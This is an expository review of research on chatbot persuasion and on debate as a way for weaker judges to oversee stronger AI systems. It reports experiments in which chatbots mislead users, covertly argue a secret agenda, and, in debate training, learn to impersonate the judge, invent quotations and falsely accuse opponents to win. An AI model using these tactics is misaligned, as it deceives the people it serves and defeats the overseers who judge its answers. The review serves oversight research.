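In all three GPT-4o experiments, most of the claims the chatbot made when promoting theories were accurate. It could still mislead people by arranging suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explained them, which checking each claim separately would miss. Making more false claims did not clearly make a model more persuasive, since Gemini made them about twice as often as Claude when promoting theories but persuaded people less.

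Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Its makers had evidently made it more inclined to stick to the truth, but people talking to a chatbot usually can't tell what instructions it has received.

Encouragingly, in the first experiment, 16% of people who talked to the debunking chatbot moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who talked to the promoting one. When a chatbot had misled people, the researchers told them so afterwards and had it rebut its own false claims. Belief then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This shows that a quick, explicit correction works, but not whether it would work months later or from a source the person trusts less than the chatbot.

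Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, randomly assigned different prompts to language models and counted the factual claims the models made. Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive. But the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This may be because a model that has to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones. So a developer who rewarded a chatbot only for changing people's minds could make it worse at correcting false beliefs.

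AI may also have an advantage over human persuaders because it can produce many claims quickly. In four experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people talked to a human or an AI without being told which. The human persuaders had to type every message during the conversation and could not start the next one while waiting for a reply.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

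In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a particular topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied a chatbot that people used for ordinary tasks. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to an AI assistant. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only at a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. The others kept the ordinary assistant, and at the end some of these had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

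Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the researchers estimated a shift of 1 percentage point from the covert persuasion, which could easily be due to chance, and 21 points from the open conversation.

One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people with the covert version never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to the platform that encouraged people to discuss the economy. The secret instructions increased the share of people who read at least one argument against their view by 51 percentage points. The effect on those people was therefore about:

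0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity is not the whole explanation. The covert arguments were also brief. Sentences that mentioned basic income typically totalled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments, but were no more persuaded.

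A laboratory experiment shows what a conversation does to the people who have it. Its effect on everyone who uses a chatbot also depends on how many of them have such a conversation:

average effect = share who have the conversation × effect on those who do

If 5% of users had a conversation that moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, the average user would move by 0.018. Such low exposure would limit correction as much as manipulation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot. But someone who asks a chatbot about a conspiracy theory has already chosen the topic, and her conversation may be more like the open one than the covert one. The laboratory results are therefore a reasonable guide to how the conversation could change her beliefs, though they are poor evidence of the effect on the public.

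The field experiment measured whether people changed their minds, not whether the changes corrected errors. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income 0.42 standard deviations away from their original views, and opponents 0.22. If one side was right, the same technique made that side's views worse.

### Do people argue back?

People can object to what a chatbot says, which they can't do with an article, but they may not bother. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), Geoff Tomaino describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. An AI wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's view, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position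 as fixed, and Tomaino thinks participants saw little point in trying to change it.

AI debunking does not seem to work because of people's knowledge that they are talking to an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that an AI still reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought it was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed on health topics despite being perceived as AI, not because of it.

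The results may differ because the tasks do. Few people care much about when to exercise, and they can change their minds without admitting a serious mistake. Someone who suspects a cover-up has a stronger reason to defend her view, and may also distrust the companies that make chatbots. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who trusted AI more changed their views more in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

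A conversation can correct people only if they take part and attend to the evidence. But arguing back less makes them easier to correct when the AI is right and easier to mislead when it is wrong. Arguing back would improve accuracy only if people objected more strongly to bad arguments than to good ones, and the evidence that they do is weak. In the first two experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's. Across all four experiments, in conversations where the chatbot followed its instructions, overall ratings of the debunking chatbot were slightly higher. Because people's own judgement protects them so little, whether a conversation corrects them depends mainly on whether the AI's individual claims and the conclusion it argues for are accurate.

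## Does competing in a debate reward AI systems for honesty?

People talking to a persuasive chatbot often can't tell whether its claims are true, but a second AI system might be able to point out the false ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on this principle. Their game is the original form of judged debate:

1. Two AI systems receive a question, and each states an answer.
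2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge, who may be much less capable than either, decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes the winner's behaviour more likely.

The debate is needed only during training. Afterwards, a developer can ask one of the systems a question and use its first answer. The systems choose what to argue and may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Many later experiments instead assigned one side the wrong answer.

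Irving and colleagues rest the proposal on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honest answers win more often and training rewards them; otherwise, it rewards deception. They considered rewarding both systems whenever both were honest, but training has no independent measure of honesty, so the two could collude on lies that fit together.

In a first test, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. They took turns revealing six of its pixels to a judge, another program that couldn't otherwise see the image. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest player had to name its false digit at the start, but 74.4% when the dishonest player could change its answer, so having to commit made lying harder. Neither player could lie about a pixel, so the test covered only misleading selections of true evidence.

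### Finding one wrong step in a thousand

A debate can reduce the work of checking a long argument. Suppose a solver presents the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, and step 700 is wrong. The judge has time to check only one step. A critic, who has also done the calculation, disputes the result.

The solver must now state the intermediate result after step 512. It is correct, so the critic says that the error lies in the second half. The solver then gives the result after step 768, which is wrong, so the critic says that the error lies between steps 513 and 768. Each round halves the stretch in dispute:

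| Round | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 513–768 |
| 3 | 641–768 |
| 4 | 641–704 |
| 5 | 673–704 |
| 6 | 689–704 |
| 7 | 697–704 |
| 8 | 697–700 |
| 9 | 699–700 |
| 10 | 700 |

The judge checks step 700 and finds the error. The solver could not have avoided detection by lying about an intermediate result, because that would only have moved the error into the other half. If the whole calculation had been right, the solver could have answered truthfully throughout, and the last step would have passed the check whichever halves the critic had chosen. Each side can therefore win by telling the truth when its claim about the calculation is correct. A calculation with a million steps would take only 20 rounds.

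Ordinary disagreements can also narrow in this way. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then has to decide only whether the passport can arrive in time, without comparing the beaches and the weather.

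### What an opponent adds in theory

Irving and colleagues made this more precise by replacing the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, which is the usual definition of a feasible calculation. What the judge can decide depends on the help it gets:

- With no help, the judge computes *H*(*q*) for a question *q*. This covers the class of problems called P.
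- With one adviser, the answer is yes if there is some argument *x* that the judge accepts: ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). This covers NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find, such as a large sudoku.
- With an opponent who replies once, the answer is yes if some argument *x* survives every possible reply *y*: ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*).
- If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the game covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes.

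PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more. One PSPACE problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. No single list of moves proves that she can, because her opponent might reply differently. But if two perfect players play the game once, a judge who knows only the rules can see who wins.

The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies *H* without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also notes that only a small number of problems come in the form of a game by default.

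### When nobody can find the flaw

In the calculation with 1,024 steps, the critic knew which half was wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can locate.

Suppose the solver claims that a 600-digit number is prime, which means that no smaller number except 1 divides it. The solver argues that no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. In fact, the number is the product of two large primes. The debaters could halve the range of possible divisors about 1,000 times, until the judge had to test only one. A critic who knew the smaller prime would win. But finding it may be infeasible, and a critic who guessed which half contained it in every round would have almost no chance of ending at the right number. Even if there were only 1,024 possible divisors, guessing would find the right one in only one debate out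 of 1,024.

In this case the critic could win another way, because quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its divisors. On other questions, a system may recognise that an answer is wrong without having a short proof. If the judge accepts every argument in which the critic can't locate a flaw, dishonest solvers can win by making their arguments long and complicated. If she rejects such arguments, honest solvers lose whenever a true answer needs a long argument.

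*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxes one of the original assumptions. In its version of debate, the honest side has the higher expected reward even if it can do only a feasible amount of computing and its opponent can do far more. This version also handles calculations that involve chance, where the halving method fails because a dishonest solver can choose a series of lucky steps that are each plausible but together lead to an extremely unlikely result.

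This version assumes an agreed procedure for answering the question, which the honest side can carry out in a feasible amount of time. Some steps may rely on human judgement. Because the procedure is fixed, a dishonest side can't choose a more confusing one. Many open-ended questions have no such procedure.

The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes how it works. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true, without having to find the flaw. The prover then picks the claim whose estimate it rates as least accurate, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that the judge can check. The prover gains by showing that the estimates were wrong. An estimator that can't locate the flaw can therefore spread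 its doubt over all the claims, and the prover can't win just by hiding the flaw among them.

But an estimator could use the same freedom to cast doubt on a sound argument. Suppose all 1,024 steps are correct and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being right. Each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover has almost no error to expose. Yet if the steps were independent, the chance that all of them were right would be 0.999<sup>1,024</sup>, or about 36%. The theory rules this out by assuming stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims never greatly change the probability of the main one. An argument with several independent lines of support might be stable, but a chain that fails if any step fails is not, so the method suits some kinds of reasoning much better than others. The theory also assumes that true claims can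 be broken down into ones the judge can check, and that the estimator responds as well as possible to the prover's strategy.

Guan and Hou trained models to play this game on questions about long texts and found that it failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. They blame a mismatch between what the game rewards in theory and what training produces in practice. That may be right, but they used a very small model, with about a billion parameters, which sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training. Their result is weak evidence about whether the game would work with capable models.

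### Mistakes that a judge makes every time

All these theories end with a judge checking a small claim. If judges make random mistakes, a majority vote among several judges will remove most of the errors, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes random mistakes from systematic error, where people get the same claim wrong however often they are asked.

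Systematic errors are more dangerous in a debate than in an ordinary survey, because the debaters influence which claim the judge checks. If judges consistently get one claim in 1,000 wrong, they will be 99.9% accurate on randomly chosen claims. But a dishonest debater whose argument contains thousands of small claims may be able to steer the debate to one of those errors and win every time. Average accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a debater can exploit the judge's errors.

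In a 2026 paper, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues discuss judge hacking, in which debaters exploit a judge's errors. According to Carro and colleagues, they show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest that juries of varied judges might reduce the risk. Variety matters because a majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the judges share. When Carro and colleagues gave most of a panel of identical AI judges the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and adding more judges did not help.

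### Training with a critic

The theory assumes perfect players, which developers can't train in practice. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about long texts. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but not when a single adviser was trained to persuade them. The researchers assigned the debaters their answers, half of them wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether training would lead a model to choose the right answer.

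Kenton and colleagues, whose critic kept a judge accurate for longer, let the solver choose its own answer. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on difficult competition mathematics, instructing it to play two roles. As solver it wrote a solution, and as critic it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged eight times whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge did not learn during training. On its own it could solve about 67% of the problems. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

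For comparison, the researchers trained one model without a critic and another on the true answers:

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the first row and the last:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The difference in the judge's reliability was more striking. The researchers measured reliability as the correlation between verdicts and true answers, where 1 means every verdict is right and 0 means the verdicts carry no information. Simple accuracy would be misleading, because a judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate if three-quarters of the solutions are right. The correlation fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

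Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers trained with a critic did not develop these tricks, although they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

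Such tricks may spread so quickly partly because they work on every question, whereas a mathematical technique works only on some. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving problems did.

Competition alone did not stop the solver from exploiting the judge. When the researchers showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The solver was rewarded for winning the judge's preference, and neither solution included criticism of the other.

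The gain in peak accuracy is less certain than it appears. It comes from comparing three training runs without a critic to four with one, and only one run used the true answers. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter when training with debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

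Two further experiments make the result more convincing. In one, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Adding a critic still improved accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic raised it almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. In the other, they told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. The researchers acknowledge that this is a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to change.

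Irving and colleagues had worried that once both systems were honest, they might lose the ability to expose lies, and one of them could start lying again. Kenton and colleagues looked for this cycle by pairing solvers from one stage of training with critics from another, and found no clear sign of it.

### A dishonest critic

Training did not make the critic honest. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received a higher reward when the judge rejected them. It often conceded that a solution was right early in training but rarely did by the end. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question.

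Kenton and colleagues accept this in principle. They compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest case whatever the truth, and they discard it after training. On their view, a critic that lies still works as intended as long as it makes the solver more accurate.

In early experiments with no limit on length, though, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, won almost every debate, and made the solver's accuracy collapse. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They now think that training with debate will teach systems to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

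*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which the critic misled the judge and the solver improved anyway. With a weak judge, debate produced more accurate solvers than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on true answers. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the four-turn version, the critic first agreed that the solution looked right, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

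It may seem odd that a solver can learn from a judge that is getting worse. But the solver's incentive depends on a difference:

reward for being right = chance that the judge accepts a right answer − chance that it accepts a wrong one

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Being right then raises the solver's chance of winning by 35 percentage points. If a harsh critic lowers these rates to 40% and 5%, the judge rejects most right answers, but being right still raises the solver's chance of winning by 35 points. The incentive to be right disappears only when the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. The judge may accept every answer when there is no critic, or reject every answer when the critic is too persuasive.

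The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain why one judge stayed reliable and the other did not:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the debaters |
| Problems | Hard, with much left to learn | Easier, and largely solved at the start |
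| Limit on the critic | 50–150 words, with unlimited hidden reasoning | 768 tokens (several hundred words) per turn |
| Training runs | Three without a critic, four with one | One of each kind |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. If nearly all solutions are right, an honest critic has to concede nearly every debate, and a critic can win more often only by misleading the judge. The word limits probably mattered too, since Kenton's critics also exploited the judge when they had no word limit. No experiment has varied these features one at a time. Wells and colleagues caution that they refined their instructions more for debate than for training without a critic.

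Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found no improvement from a fixed critic in early experiments, and concluded that solver and critic must learn together. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, approximated training by generating up to 20 responses and keeping the most successful. Adding a critic stopped solvers from winning with wrong answers, but optimising the critic as well brought only small gains in accuracy that could be due to chance. The study used ten programming problems, and choosing among a model's existing responses can't produce the new strategies that training might, so it is weak evidence against training the critic.

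A critic must also convince the judge that its assessment is correct. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train the critic. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, similarly conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of simply accepting them.

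### Do models argue better for what they believe?

These experiments measure whether answers are right, not whether they are honest. A system can honestly give a wrong answer, or argue for a right answer that it believes is wrong. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to study honesty directly, using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answers.

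The researchers first put about 300 questions to four models, asking each question five times and then again in different words. They treated a model's consistent answer as its belief and dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145. They then told each model that it would have to persuade a judge whose character suggested the opposite view, such as a vengeful person, and asked it to choose a side to argue. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. A model that is trying to persuade may therefore abandon its own position before the debate begins.

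In the debates, the models argued both sides of the questions before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers told to judge objectively. The results were more encouraging, as debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

However, the judge may often have already favoured the side that the debater believed in, because language models learn from similar text and often give similar answers to moral questions. When a different model compared arguments by the same debater for opposite sides, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better, especially in clarity and relevance. This result fits the explanation that the judge shared the debaters' opinions, since we would expect the reverse if sincerity made arguments stronger.

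When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage, much like the critics who spoke last in the experiments by Wells and colleagues. Having both debaters write at the same time removes this advantage, but it also stops each from answering the other's latest point.

### From mathematics to moral questions

The success in mathematics shows that an opponent can make it harder for a system to exploit a weaker judge's mistakes, at least when the opponent is limited. This also matters for moral questions, because AI judges of those questions have weaknesses that a system could learn to exploit.

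But mathematics is close to the best case for debate, because the judge can check a step that a critic says is wrong. Some parts of a moral argument can be checked too. Two systems debating Condorcet's plan for gradual emancipation could narrow their dispute to his forecast of disorder, or point out that he demanded immediate rights for women. They could not narrow it in the same way if they agreed on the facts and disagreed about how much a risk of disorder counts against a person's freedom. That judgement depends on the whole case, and dividing it into smaller claims may leave out what matters.

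A judge's moral errors are also likely to be systematic. A judge who thought that enslaved people's testimony counted for little would probably reject every argument that relied on it. Training would then reward systems for leaving such arguments out, and an honest critic would lose however good its reasons were. Irving and colleagues wrote that one could expect debate to work for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it would move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. They suggested testing debate on questions where people answering alone tend to be biased, to see whether the bias shrinks as the debate gets longer.

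A failure would also be harder to notice without an answer key like the one Kenton and colleagues had. They suggest using a more powerful AI judge as a substitute. On a moral question, though, agreeing with that judge would be an improvement only if its own moral views were sound.

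## Does hearing an AI debate make judges more accurate?

Debate can reward AI systems for being right only if judges side with right answers more often than wrong ones. Most experiments measure judges' accuracy without training the AI systems. A judge picks between a right and a wrong answer to a question, then hears a debate or a consultancy and picks again. Some researchers skip the first pick and compare judges who hear a debate with judges who get no help.

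Researchers usually assign each debater an answer to defend. In consultancy, they assign a single adviser the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, without telling the judge which.

### Stories the judge cannot read

In an early study, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people short debates between human debaters to help them answer hard reading-comprehension questions, but accuracy did not rise significantly. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a story that was hidden from the judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that debate no longer helped judges in Michael's study when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

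*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that judges were more accurate when the AI debaters were more persuasive. The models argued about science-fiction stories that the judges could not see. Software marked each quotation that came from the story, so debaters could not pass off invented ones as genuine.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
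|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the stories score about 89% or a little higher on such questions, so human judges who heard a debate were nearly as accurate as people who could read the stories. Khan and colleagues also had the models write several versions of each argument and use the most persuasive one. AI judges became more accurate when both debaters did this, but less accurate when a lone adviser did.

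These debates mostly helped judges by finding passages for them. AI judges given the full text scored 92.5%, so a judge who can read the story should do so. Kenton and colleagues therefore added tasks, including mathematics and science questions, on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so that the debaters' only advantage was greater ability. On these tasks, judges still did better with debate than with consultancy, but hardly better than when they answered alone. Of the four AI judges tested on the text-only questions, one did significantly better with debate than alone. The weakest judge did worse with debate, as did a judge that was the same model as the debaters. Three rounds of argument helped judges no more than one round did.

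### Judging claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues selected judges for their existing opinions, which people usually bring to a dispute. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about COVID-19. The other half thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. One claim they judged was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. The advisers could cite both reliable and unreliable websites, and judges could question them over three rounds.

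Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debate sessions, and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. The published accuracies and rates of switching also let us count corrections and corruptions:

| Judges and format | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| All, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) | 61.4% → 60.0% |
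| Sceptics, debate | 38 of 82 (46%) | 23 of 134 (17%) | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Sceptics, consultancy | 44 of 90 (49%) | 33 of 131 (25%) | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The formats differed mainly in how many right answers judges gave up, both among all the judges and among the mainstream ones alone. Sceptical judges, however, improved with either format. They ended 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but that difference could easily be chance. Most of debate's overall advantage came from the mainstream judges.

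Judges also had a better sense of how much they knew after debate than after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. A Brier score measures the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than if they had reported 50% confidence every time.

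The comparison has a serious weakness, because the researchers did not assign judges to the two formats at random. All 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then invited 51 of them back for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, so some of debate's advantage may come from better or more practised judges. Judges' first answers were only slightly more accurate in the debates than in the consultancies, but the accuracy of first answers is a poor measure of how carefully judges weighed arguments.

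### Supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules

In the experiments Carro and colleagues published in October 2026, each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so no one could improve with practice. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that many people have not followed. For example, judges had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only researched them and found them unviable. About half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that no aircraft can reliably fly faster than sound.

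The study collected 507 human judgements across five conditions. In the main debate condition, which had 92 judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 judges who heard a single adviser (consultancy), it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. After debate, 19 of the 54 judges who started wrong (35%) switched to the right answer, and 4 of the 38 who started right (11%) switched to the wrong one. After consultancy, 16 of the 39 who started wrong (41%) switched to the right answer, and 18 of the 41 who started right (44%) switched to the wrong one.

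This is the same pattern as in the COVID-19 study, with different debaters, questions and participants. In both studies, adding an opponent helped judges who were already right to stay right, but it did not increase the share of errors that judges corrected.

The 16-point gain needs more caution because the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, and below the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy would have risen somewhat if unsure people had just guessed again. Guessing can't be the whole explanation, though, because it would have turned more right answers wrong than the four that were actually lost. The final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.8% are close enough for chance to explain the difference, and the paper reports no direct test of it. Among people who began with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% after debate, so most of their answers were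 still wrong.

Another condition tested whether hearing a debate on one question helped judges answer a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy on the new question was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The researchers suggest that the benefit transferred, because these judges did about as well as others did on the question they had heard debated. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and the uncertainty on the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result is compatible with either full transfer or none.

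Neither this study nor the COVID-19 one had a comparison group that, without any dialogue, thought again or read the same facts in an ordinary article. Carro and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment by Li Shi and colleagues in which debates among AI characters shifted people's beliefs no more than conventional search results did. That experiment measured belief change rather than accuracy, but it is a reason to doubt that the debate format is essential.

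### AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate, narrowly missing statistical significance, and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than chance.

The researchers then instructed AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief. After a debate, Claude's accuracy rose slightly with the true belief (91% to 93%) and fell with the false one (13% to 8%). A lone adviser had the opposite effect, lowering Claude's accuracy with the true belief (92% to 75%) and raising it with the false one (11% to 21%). Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose by ten points overall after debate. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told judges to answer from the assigned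 point of view but also to change their minds if the reasons were good enough. A model that stuck to its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than misjudging the arguments.

Rahman and colleagues found that role-play could make GPT-4o more accurate. When it imitated their human participants, including their politics and their beliefs about COVID-19, its accuracy after debate was 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a role.

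### Juries

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges do better than one by grouping people who had read the same debate into threes and counting their votes. Majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards, the best result in the study.

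Voting explains why those gains of more than 19 points are larger than the gain for individual judges; the debate itself was no more effective. Across the three experiments that supplied these judges, individual accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. By Condorcet's theorem, three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the researchers observed. Majority voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time and raises it when each is right more than half the time, so it widened the gap between accuracy before and after the debate.

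In another condition, two to four people discussed the debate in a chatroom for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Judges who each discussed the debate with two AI models did not become significantly more accurate either.

For AI juries, variety mattered more than size. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-member panels of different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The varied panels also had different personas, such as a religious person or a lifelong Republican, so the benefit may come from the models, the personas or both. The study did not test a simple vote among varied AI judges, which might have done as well as discussion with less computation.

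### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

An adviser who is wrong half the time is a poor adviser, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes consultancy a weak comparison. The COVID-19 results show how much depends on it. Judges ended up right 84% of the time when their adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If an adviser is right with probability *q*, then:

accuracy after consultancy = 0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*)

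With *q* at one half, this gives about 60%. With *q* at about 0.7, it gives 70.1%, which is what judges achieved with debate. An adviser that was right more often than that would have been more useful than a debate, assuming judges responded to it in the same way.

AI models are often more accurate than that. When Kenton and colleagues had the adviser argue for the answer it would have chosen itself, it was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. They compared hearing this adviser with hearing a debate in which one side defended its own choice and the other had to oppose it. Judges were more accurate with the adviser on the hidden-text questions. On the other questions, weaker judges also did better with the adviser, but the strongest judge did about equally well with both.

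Judges believed the adviser about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, they were slightly less accurate when the first debater had chosen the right answer and much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one. So a person who wants an answer from a generally reliable system may be better off without a debate, but someone worried about the cases where the system is wrong has good reason to want one.

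For training, an adviser that is wrong half the time is a fairer comparison than it looks, because what matters there is the gap between a right adviser's chance of success and a wrong one's. In the COVID-19 consultancies, a right adviser succeeded 84% of the time and a wrong one 63%, a difference of 21 points. In the debates, the side with the right answer won 70% of the time and the side with the wrong answer 30%, a difference of 40 points. In both formats, as long as the adviser is right half the time:

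reward for being right = 2 × judge's accuracy − 1

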